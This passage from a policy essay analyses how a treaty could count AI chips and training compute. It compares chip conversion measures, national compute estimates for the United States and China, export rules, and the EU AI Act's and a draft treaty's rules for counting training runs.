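Scher and colleagues have already fixed part of their definition. The earlier text of the agreement counted only speed. The revised paper adds a memory test, under which a cluster also needs monitoring if its chips have more total memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). The next table shows how many chips of each kind an owner could keep without monitoring under each test. The table uses the 4-bit TPP for the B300.

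| Chip | Speed test alone | Memory test alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| B300 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 10 | 10 |

Without the memory test, an owner could keep 106 H20s unmonitored, with more than 10,000 GB of memory between them. That would be enough to run some of the largest models whose parameters are public, such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 1,340 GB at 16 bits. The memory test also solves the B300 problem in this case, since seven B300s would have about 2,000 GB and would need monitoring whichever number format the parties chose.

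According to the paper, the memory test is meant to prevent illegal training spread over many small sites. Such training is easier when each site can hold a complete copy of the model, because the sites can then work longer before exchanging results.

The second test could use memory bandwidth instead of memory capacity. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, relaxed its policy on sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as the H200. If Scher and colleagues had used bandwidth, an owner could keep 16 Ascend 910Cs unmonitored instead of ten, because Huawei's chip has a lot of memory but reads it rather slowly. The better choice depends on whether the parties are more worried about the size of the model that a small site can hold, which capacity limits, or how quickly the site can run it,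 which bandwidth limits.

### Two earlier attempts to rate computers

Governments have tried before to rate every computer's performance with a single number. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. From the early 1990s they rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger group of states that took over much of CoCom's work, kept this measure until it agreed on a replacement in December 2005.

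The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) contains the full calculation, which runs to several pages. In outline, an exporter first worked out how many operations per second each processing element could perform. The exporter then adjusted this rate for the length of the numbers:

theoretical performance = rate × (1/3 + bit length / 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as a half. Finally, the exporter added the elements together, counting the fastest in full and the others at 75% or less, depending on how they were connected. Four elements of 100 Mtops each that shared a memory came to 100 + 3 × 75 = 325 Mtops.

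This adjustment for bit length gave more weight to operations on short numbers than TPP does. If a processor's speed doubles each time the numbers become half as long, its TPP is the same at every length, but its CTP at 16 bits is twice its CTP at 64 bits. Manufacturers gave the processors in ordinary computers this ability in the 1990s, when they added fast operations on short numbers for sound and video. The CTP formula then overstated how powerful these cheap machines were for scientific work.

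The thresholds also soon became too low as computers got faster. In *Computers* (1994), the US Bureau of Export Administration raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 Mtops, and the United States was already seeking 2,000. Raising the thresholds couldn't correct the formula, which ranked computers in the wrong order.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced CTP in US rules in April 2006. It is much shorter:

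APP = weight × 64-bit FLOP/s, added up over all processors

The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted FLOP/s. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security's handbook for exporters, gives worked examples for several machines. A vector processor in the Cray X1E supercomputer performed 0.018 teraflops and counted as 0.0163 weighted teraflops. An AMD Opteron performed 0.0052 teraflops and counted as 0.00156. The Cray processor was about 3.5 times as fast but counted for more than ten times as much. A machine reached the main control threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops with about 46 of these Cray processors or about 480 Opterons, if the rules added all of them together.

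The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives several reasons for dropping CTP. The old formula undervalued vector supercomputers relative to large groups of ordinary processors, even though the vector machines mattered more for national security. Operations on short numbers could inflate a score by up to a factor of two. The calculation was also difficult, and the handbook adds that it sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design. Even with these details, experts had trouble agreeing on the correct value.

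The agency had also considered counting processors, or including the bandwidth of the memory and of the connections between processors. It rejected these options because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. This objection is weaker for AI chips, whose makers usually list memory capacity and bandwidth on the data sheet. Twenty years later, the agency uses memory bandwidth as one of its two limits for China.

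APP is still used in its own field, and Intel lists APP values for its processors. But it would be useless for counting AI compute, because a processor that cannot work with 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero. This apparently includes the Ascend 910C, China's best AI chip, since Huawei's engineers list only 16-bit and 8-bit formats for it. The formula's designers had scientific computing in mind, where 64-bit numbers were essential, and they could hardly have guessed that shorter numbers would become so important.

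### Choices for a treaty drafter

According to the handbook, an export rating should be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. A treaty would need a rating with much the same properties, except that the auditor might come from a rival country. There are at least four ways to write the conversion.

The simplest method is to use one measure, most likely a chip's highest total processing performance (TPP) in any number format. Officials could calculate it from data sheets and add it up across any number of chips. But manufacturers can design around a single measure. The H20 has a low TPP and excellent memory, and a treaty based on TPP would reward both sides for building more chips like it.

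The parties could instead calculate each chip's value by two measures and use the higher one. If the measures were TPP and memory capacity, the H20 would count as 1.2 H100s, the H200 as 1.76 and the Ascend 910C as 1.6. It would be difficult to design a useful AI chip that scored low on both. However, a million H20s would then count for more than a million H100s, although training a model on them would take nearly seven times as long. A government that owned mainly H20s would have good reason to object. Scher and colleagues instead add up speed and memory separately and test the two sums. That works for a threshold that triggers inspections, where overcounting only leads to a few extra visits. Overcounting is harder to accept when the total determines how many chips a country has to give up.

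A fixed table would assign each type of chip a negotiated value, as START I did for missiles. Inspectors would only have to identify a chip and look it up. The negotiators could also compromise on a number that no formula produces, such as 0.5 for the H20. But the table would need a new row for every new chip, and probably a provisional formula for chips that the parties had not yet discussed. It would also need a rule for chips that their owners can later make faster. Under the 2006 handbook, a computer was rated as the manufacturer shipped it and rated again after any upgrade. An exporter can keep track of its own customers' upgrades, but a treaty partner might never hear about them.

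Finally, the parties could run an agreed task on samples of each chip and compare the results. This would come closest to measuring the chips' actual performance. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found the Ascend 910C performs only about 60% as well as Nvidia's chip, although he puts its TPP at 80% of the Nvidia chip's. He identifies the Nvidia chip as the H100 in one passage and the H200 in another. The two are similar in speed but differ somewhat in memory.

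Even for a single system, the result depends on the method of comparison. Huawei's CloudMatrix, which has 384 Ascend chips, is equivalent to 292 H100s by TPP, about 230 by DeepSeek's result and 614 by memory capacity.

The weakness of a test is that it measures the software as well as the chip. According to the handbook, tuning the software can double the speed of some applications. A government that wanted a low count could run the test with badly tuned software and keep the better version for its own use. A country's total could also rise because its programmers improved the software, even if it installed no new chips.

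The history of APP suggests combining a test with a fixed table. In 2004 the US Departments of Defense and Energy assessed supercomputers with benchmark tests, and the Bureau drew on test results when it chose the weights of 0.9 and 0.3. After that, exporters needed only the formula and a data sheet. Treaty parties could likewise test each type of chip once, with software that both sides had inspected, and write the result into the table. They would still have to bargain over the values. If China owned a million Ascend 910Cs, rating the chip at 0.76 instead of 0.60 would add the equivalent of 160,000 H100s to its total.

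## Adding up a country's chips

Once each type of chip has a value, a government can add up its national total. It still has to decide which chips to include, and analysts who compare the United States with China have chosen differently. Their estimates of the American lead range from about 3:1 to 12:1.

### Which chips to include

No clear line separates AI chips from other processors, since a graphics card for video games can also run a small AI model. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as chips designed mainly for AI, but say this may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. In practice they rely on size, requiring monitoring for any group of chips that could train or run AI models once it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents.

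But holdings below this threshold add up. If 10,000 companies each owned 16 H100s, they would have 160,000 between them, with none in a cluster that needs monitoring. Under an earlier version of the draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, governments would make a "reasonable effort" to track sales of more than one H100-equivalent. That is probably enough for a limit on training. For a national ceiling, the parties could agree on an allowance for small holdings instead of trying to count them.

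Old chips add less to a country's total than their numbers suggest, because the conversion rate gives them a low value. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. Those chips count as about 62,000 H100s. Knowing when to remove an old chip from the total is harder, because analysts mostly add up past sales and rarely learn when an owner has thrown a chip away. The Scher draft counts a broken chip until inspectors certify its destruction, and the same rule would work for old chips.

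Chips in storage should also count, because their owner can install them later without telling anyone. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, customers may need additional time to bring delivered chips online. Sites under construction should not count, because an unfinished building has no computing speed, and counting both the building and the chips ordered for it would count the same capacity twice.

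Suppose a country has one million H100s in use and 200,000 in warehouses, and is building a site for another 500,000 that Nvidia has not yet made. Its total is 1.0, 1.2 or 1.7 million, depending on whether the count includes stored and planned chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) separates Nvidia's chips into deployed, installing and announced.

A country's total can be far too high if it includes planned sites as well as existing ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) puts the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents. A few months later, Epoch AI put the world total at just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). TRG took its data from Epoch's list of AI clusters. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that also uses Epoch's data has a separate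 chart for clusters planned up to 2030, so TRG probably added planned sites to existing ones.

### Whose total a chip joins

Oracle, an American company, has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia, that analysts have linked to Chinese tenants. Oracle had also reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years. It cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

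Suppose that all these chips had been in Batam and that each was equivalent to one H100. A treaty that counted chips by territory would add 100,000 to Indonesia's total. One that counted by owner would add them to the American total, and one that counted by user would add them to China's. Without an agreed rule, all three countries might leave the chips out of their totals. Indonesia could say that an American company owns them, the United States could say that a Chinese company uses them, and China could say that they are in Indonesia.

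Territory is the easiest of these to check, because the host government can let inspectors in and cut off the power. But a country could stay under its ceiling by renting chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It also calculates from Epoch's data that three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold 94% of the tracked overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If Malaysia had not signed the treaty, a count by territory would leave out the compute in those three data centres.

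Counting by owner fits the records that companies keep. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) uses this method, and its Chinese total consists of chips that Epoch infers were sold to companies based in China. It does not estimate where the chips are. However, counting by owner can give different results for cases that most people would consider alike. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned the applications without acting on them. If the sales had gone through, an ownership rule would have counted these chips as Chinese, but not identical chips that the same two companies rented nearby.

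An ownership rule also has to deal with subsidiaries. US export controls do so by looking at the ultimate parent company. In May 2026, BIS clarified that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

In November 2026 BIS extended this approach to users. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know that it gives a company with a Chinese parent access to a total TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. BIS (2026) presented the rule as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipments. This was a considerable change, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

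Counting chips by user comes closest to showing who benefits from them, but it is also the most work. A customer can sublet its capacity or use it to train a model for someone else. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the American rule covers both cases, and that officials will presume a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide information about its customers. A national total based on users could also change every time a lease ended. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that an installed chip may need a new authorisation if the data centre starts to rent it to a different kind of customer.

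The American rule has gaps that a treaty would have to close. It does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, or one that uses foreign chips only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that selects videos for a user. ChinaTalk thinks BIS will close the first gap. The second could be large, since the company that runs the two biggest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

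A reasonable compromise would be to count chips in a country that has signed the treaty toward that country's total, and chips elsewhere toward the total of the country where the user's ultimate parent company is based. Each chip would then count once. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, but they would count toward the American ceiling and the American government could switch them off.

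### When chips form one cluster

If a treaty counts every chip in a country, the way the chips are connected doesn't affect the national total. The connections do matter if the treaty counts only clusters above a certain size, as in the Scher draft, or if it also limits the largest cluster.

Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if the owner has networked them to work on a task together. So three servers with eight H100s each in the same building form a cluster of 24 chips and need monitoring.

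The authors chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower. That is very slow within a data centre, where an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, 288 times as fast.

A connection this slow may still be enough for low-bandwidth training methods such as Google DeepMind's. The parameters of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 1,340 GB at 16 bits each. A 10 Gbit/s connection, well under the limit, could transmit them in about 18 minutes, so two sites that exchanged results a few times a day would spend little of their time waiting. The condition about working together is meant to cover cases like this.

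The wording could also include too much. Suppose three universities each have eight H100s and a 10 Gbit/s internet connection. If officials add up the three connections, they get 30 Gbit/s, and the universities count as one cluster of 24 chips even if they have never worked together. The treaty should probably apply the bandwidth test to each pair of sites.

The November export rule has a broader test. It adds up "linked" data centres, which, according to Katten's summary, include sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Cloud companies commonly do these things to keep services running when one site fails, so the test could count sites as linked even if they would never train a model together. That does little harm when the consequence is a licence application, but it would matter more if a treaty used the same definition to ban clusters above a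 certain size.

### Why the published totals differ

The lowest estimate of the American lead comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. (One heading gives 4.8 million for China, but the items below it add up to 4.6 million.) The highest estimate comes from Phillips-Robins and Tan, who put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026 without showing how they calculated it.

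Much of this difference arises because CSIS counted chips, while Phillips-Robins and Tan compared computing power. The Chinese figure includes 1.9 million H20 and B20 chips, which Nvidia modified for the Chinese market. If each counted as 0.15 of an H100, the rate for the H20, they would equal only 285,000 H100s. Harithas acknowledges that the gap in computing power is larger than the gap in chips.

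The analysts also disagree about the number of chips, which the choice of unit can't explain. CSIS lists 790,000 A800s and H800s, two older Nvidia models made for China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,500 of them, less than a third as many.

The rules for inclusion and attribution also make a large difference. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes remote access and smuggled chips. It cites a world total of 20 million from Epoch. If the American share is 72%, as Epoch's latest data suggest, the United States has about 14.4 million. ChinaTalk has said that remote access made up more than a third of its estimate from April 2026, and it put smuggled chips at about 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. From these figures one can work out roughly what different rules would give:

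| What counts as Chinese | H100-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| All chips that Chinese companies use | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |
| Only chips in China | about 1.85 million | 8 to 1 |
| Only chips in China, without smuggled ones | about 1.4 million | 10 to 1 |

The American lead doubles even though no chips move. Phillips-Robins and Tan may have arrived at their ratio this way, though that is a guess.

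The estimates themselves are uncertain by about as much. ChinaTalk is 90% confident that its Chinese total lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million, which would put the American lead anywhere from 3 to 1 to 8 to 1. A companion article in ChinaTalk checked the figure by estimating how much computing Chinese companies need, and also arrived at 2.8 million, but this is limited support because the result depends on a rough assumption. The author calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for its known work, then assumed that about 20% of its chips are in operation at a given time. He considers 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

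### Exaflops that don't match

CSIS makes a second comparison, which is less reliable than the first although it looks more precise. According to CSIS, five American AI companies had the equivalent of 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024, or about 8,840 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). China aimed to have a national computing network of more than 300 exaflops by 2025. CSIS concludes that the American companies had roughly 30 times as much computing power.

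The American figure assumes 4 petaflops (4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) per H100. CSIS doesn't state the number format for this figure or the Chinese one, but 4 petaflops matches the highest speed on Nvidia's data sheet, 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. That speed requires the chip to skip zeros, which the TPP formula excludes. The table below shows the American figure recalculated for other formats from Nvidia's data sheet and compares each result with 300 exaflops.

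| H100 speed used | Speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | American total, exaflops | Ratio to 300 exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, skipping zeros | about 4,000 | 8,840 | 29 to 1 |
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 4,374 | 15 to 1 |
| 16 bits | 989 | 2,186 | 7 to 1 |
| 32 bits, ordinary arithmetic | 67 | 148 | 0.5 to 1 |

If the Chinese planners meant ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, their target would be twice the American figure, so the ratio of 30 to 1 has no clear meaning until someone finds out what the 300 refers to. The larger target would not show that China was ahead, since hardly anybody trains large models in 32-bit arithmetic. The Chinese figure is also a government's target for a national network, while the American figure is an estimate of what five companies own. Harithas suggests that the target may be a deliberate feint.

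### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI has the most detailed public data, and its estimates also depend on the method. Its newest estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and figures for Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the result, which counts compute by territory: since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reports on the same data, adds that China received 18% of the chips by number and that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

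An older Epoch AI dataset adds up individual clusters instead. In May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the total in that dataset and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. According to the Federal Reserve's note, the Chinese figures in such data cover only verified systems, so they are a lower bound.

Smuggling is probably the largest source of error in counting China's chips. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, by tracing how chips left legitimate supply chains and by looking at black-market sales inside China. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled up to the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch says the median would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. With everything else unchanged, the range for smuggling alone would put the total anywhere between about 1.6 and 2.9 million.

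Customs records can show where to look for smuggled chips, though they don't remove this problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The American total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the computing power of Google's own TPU chips between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those figures is half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Under a treaty, Google could report the actual number, but no company will report its smuggled chips, so most of the remaining error would be in the Chinese total.

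### Does the total matter?

Harithas thinks the national total is the wrong measure. In his view, China only needs enough chips in one place for at least one Chinese developer to match the best American models, even if the United States has more chips overall. He thinks China can already build clusters as large as the biggest American ones. If he is right, a treaty based on national totals could mislead both sides about who is ahead.

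Consider two states that each have one million H100-equivalents. State A has 800,000 of them in one cluster, and State B has 100 separate sites with 10,000 each. Both run their chips at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

State A's cluster: 800,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

One of State B's sites: 10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

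State A and State B have equal totals, but A can train a model with 80 times as much computation as B can. One of B's sites would need almost 20 years to catch up with what A does in three months. Harithas's objection is correct if the question is who can train the largest model soon.

The two states are equal for most other purposes, and a treaty based only on the size of the largest cluster would not reflect this. Running a finished model takes few chips. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits fits into the memory of 17 H100s, so each state could run about 59,000 copies at once. If Barnett's trend continues, the median research innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so each state could run 1,000 such experiments at once.

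State B could also put its chips together later. It would need a large building, a lot of electricity and probably many months, but no new chips. The total therefore limits how large a cluster B could build if it left the agreement, so even a party worried only about training would want to know the total.

Training across several sites narrows the difference further. Suppose State B trained one model at all 100 sites and lost a fifth of its speed to slow connections. It would have the equivalent of 800,000 chips, the same as A's cluster. If it lost half its speed, training would take 144 days instead of 90. The Google DeepMind research on low-bandwidth training suggests that something like this may be possible, but nobody is publicly known to have done it with a hundred sites. CSIS says that China is reportedly training models in several data centres at once, and that doing this well would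 require further breakthroughs.

There is little public evidence yet of the concentration that Harithas expects in China. According to Epoch, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A single site is weak evidence, especially as Harithas also expects China to hide its largest clusters, perhaps next to aluminium smelters, which already use a lot of power.

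A rough estimate based on ChinaTalk's model is that China uses about 6 million H100-equivalents, of which 3.6 million are in large clusters. China rents 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is a fifth of all the compute it uses but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, for which ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The estimate assumes that nearly all the rented chips are in such clusters, and ChinaTalk calls its own numbers illustrative.

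American compute is spread out too, though among companies more than among small sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, around a tenth of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute is not held by the leading developers. A national total would count all American compute, including chips owned by rival companies that would pool them for one model only if the government forced them to.

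The parties could exchange two numbers, the national total and the size of the largest cluster. That would have been enough to tell State A from State B. Exchanging the numbers would not settle whether each should have its own limit.

### Totals in US export policy

The United States has already tried to limit other countries' total computing power, though through export controls rather than an agreement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the chips most countries could buy, exempted a small group of close allies and banned exports to China and Russia. According to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, the rule was also meant to keep at least half of American companies' AI chips for domestic users. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce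 it. An export rule formally ended it in November 2026.

In January 2026 BIS allowed companies to apply for licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China, up to 50% of the volume of each chip sold in the United States. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers, which would put the cap at 850,000. Including a similar chip from AMD brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. The cap applies to each type of chip separately, so if the administration approved every type that the rule covers, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

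CNAS also describes the 50% limit as a statement of policy, because the administration can approve sales above it whenever it likes. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires exporters to list any remote users in China and several other countries, including users elsewhere whose parent company is in one of them, which would help with a count by user. It is unclear how many H200s China will buy. By April 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, over twice what CNAS thinks the cap allows. But CNAS cites reports from January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chips could not enter the country, and in November Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China had ordered few of them.

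The proposal closest to a national ceiling came in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the Commerce Department to keep China's total computing power at or below 10% of the American total. He would count both the chips China makes and those foreign companies sell to it, using a yearly estimate by US intelligence agencies.

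On the rough figures above, 10% of the American total would be 1.44 million H100-equivalents. By Moolenaar's definition, which leaves out smuggled and rented chips, China had about 1.4 million, just under the cap. If all the chips that Chinese companies used were counted, it would have been at almost twice the cap. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who favour a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, doubt that intelligence agencies are suited to making such commercial estimates. In 2025 the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said 800,000, and an error of that size would determine a whole year's export licences.

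Moolenaar has since dropped the national cap. His SCALE Act, which the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) announced in April 2026, would instead test each type of chip. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*, American companies could sell China chips up to 10% better than the best that China can make in large numbers. If that chip is the Ascend 910C, with a TPP of about 12,000, the limit would be about 13,200, and the H200 would exceed it.

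Such a test is much easier to apply, because officials only have to examine a chip, not count all the chips in China. But it would allow China to buy any number of chips just below the limit. Moolenaar himself had warned in his letter of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". The bill had no cosponsors in June, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in committee in August.

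The November rule on remote access does not set a national total either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The rule's threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. On a literal reading, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of 50 unconnected sites, 35,000 in all, without any supplier needing a licence under that threshold.

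## Counting the compute used to train a model

A limit on training compute requires a figure for each training run, which developers usually have to estimate, either from the model or from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods for companies that have to count compute under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

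### Two ways to count

For a standard language model, the count from the model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then works out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more.

The count from the hardware is chips × peak speed × utilisation (the share of the peak achieved) × time. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 6,000 H100s for 41 days (3.54 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

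From the model: 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

From the hardware: 6,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.54 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second figure is a third higher, but both could be right. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of a prediction and calculate them again when they adjust the parameters. If they repeat the whole prediction, the chips perform eight operations per parameter instead of six, which would explain the difference. The European Commission leaves out this repeated work, so the developer would report 6.3 × 10²⁴. An inspector who saw only the chips would not know how much repeated work to subtract.

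Utilisation is the weakest part of the hardware count. One of the European Commission's examples is a one-billion-parameter language model that used 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the guidelines estimate 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach that figure by the other formula, the model would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. Either the chips ran at much less than 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work. The guidelines apply only one method to each example, so this discrepancy is easy to miss.

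The count from the model can also be badly wrong if it includes parameters that the model doesn't use for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines the parameter number in the formula as the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but, according to its developer, uses about 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

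The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.17 × 10²⁵. This matters little if crossing the threshold only brings extra duties. If a treaty banned runs above the threshold, it would need to specify whether the best estimate or the top of the range must stay below it.

The treaty would also have to specify how to count operations at different numerical precisions. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their bit length. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. They don't say how to convert, but if the conversion is proportional to bit length, 10²⁴ operations on 32-bit numbers would count as 2 × 10²⁴. The same number of 8-bit operations would still count as 10²⁴, so using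 numbers shorter than 16 bits wouldn't lower the count. An H100 has almost the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, but at 8 bits it would reach a limit on training FLOP twice as fast.

### What belongs to a run

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples and train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from scored results. They may also use synthetic data, which another AI model has generated. The table compares how the two texts treat this work.

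| Compute spent on | Scher and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Separate runs with their own limit | Added to the model's total |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded data, unless the data are public |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from | A separate run | Does not count towards the new model |
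| Failed experiments | Count as runs if they train a model | Do not count if they only teach the researchers something |
| Merging several trained models | Not mentioned | The models' totals are added together |

As a general rule, the European Commission says developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. They explicitly include large searches for the best training settings, in which a developer tries many versions and keeps one. The EU rule would probably leave out the compute used to train most of the rejected versions.

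The difference is largest when a small model learns from a large one, a method called distillation. Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU rule counts both, so the small model's total is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a literal reading of Scher's definition, the total includes only the 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the small model.

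Now suppose the large model wrote ten times as much text and the developer kept only the best tenth. The European Commission would also count the compute used to generate the discarded text, which would put the small model above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and make it a presumed systemic risk. But if the developer published the data, the compute used to generate them would no longer count. The Commission makes this exception because published synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The exception is practical, but it would be an obvious loophole in a treaty.

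Neither text counts the compute used to train the large model toward the small model's total, even if it was 10²⁶ FLOP. One practical reason to leave it out is that a developer may not know how much compute went into another company's model. But leaving it out makes the small model's total a poor measure of the compute behind its abilities. Scher's draft partly addresses this by banning the training of new large models, though existing ones would still be available as teachers.

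Merging models has a similar effect. Ten related models trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would all be below the EU threshold, but a model made by averaging their parameters would have used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Under Scher's draft, ten runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP could all stay below the banned level, and averaging the results might not count as training. Inspectors could still prevent this, since runs of that size need approval and may use only approved techniques.

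A country's total also needs a rule against double counting. If a developer pre-trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 10²⁴ to make each of ten versions, the training compute for each version is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding these figures gives 1.1 × 10²⁶, although the developer performed only 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission avoids this for a single developer by treating everything the developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. A treaty that added up national training compute could count each operation once, in the year it took place.

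### Counting reinforcement learning

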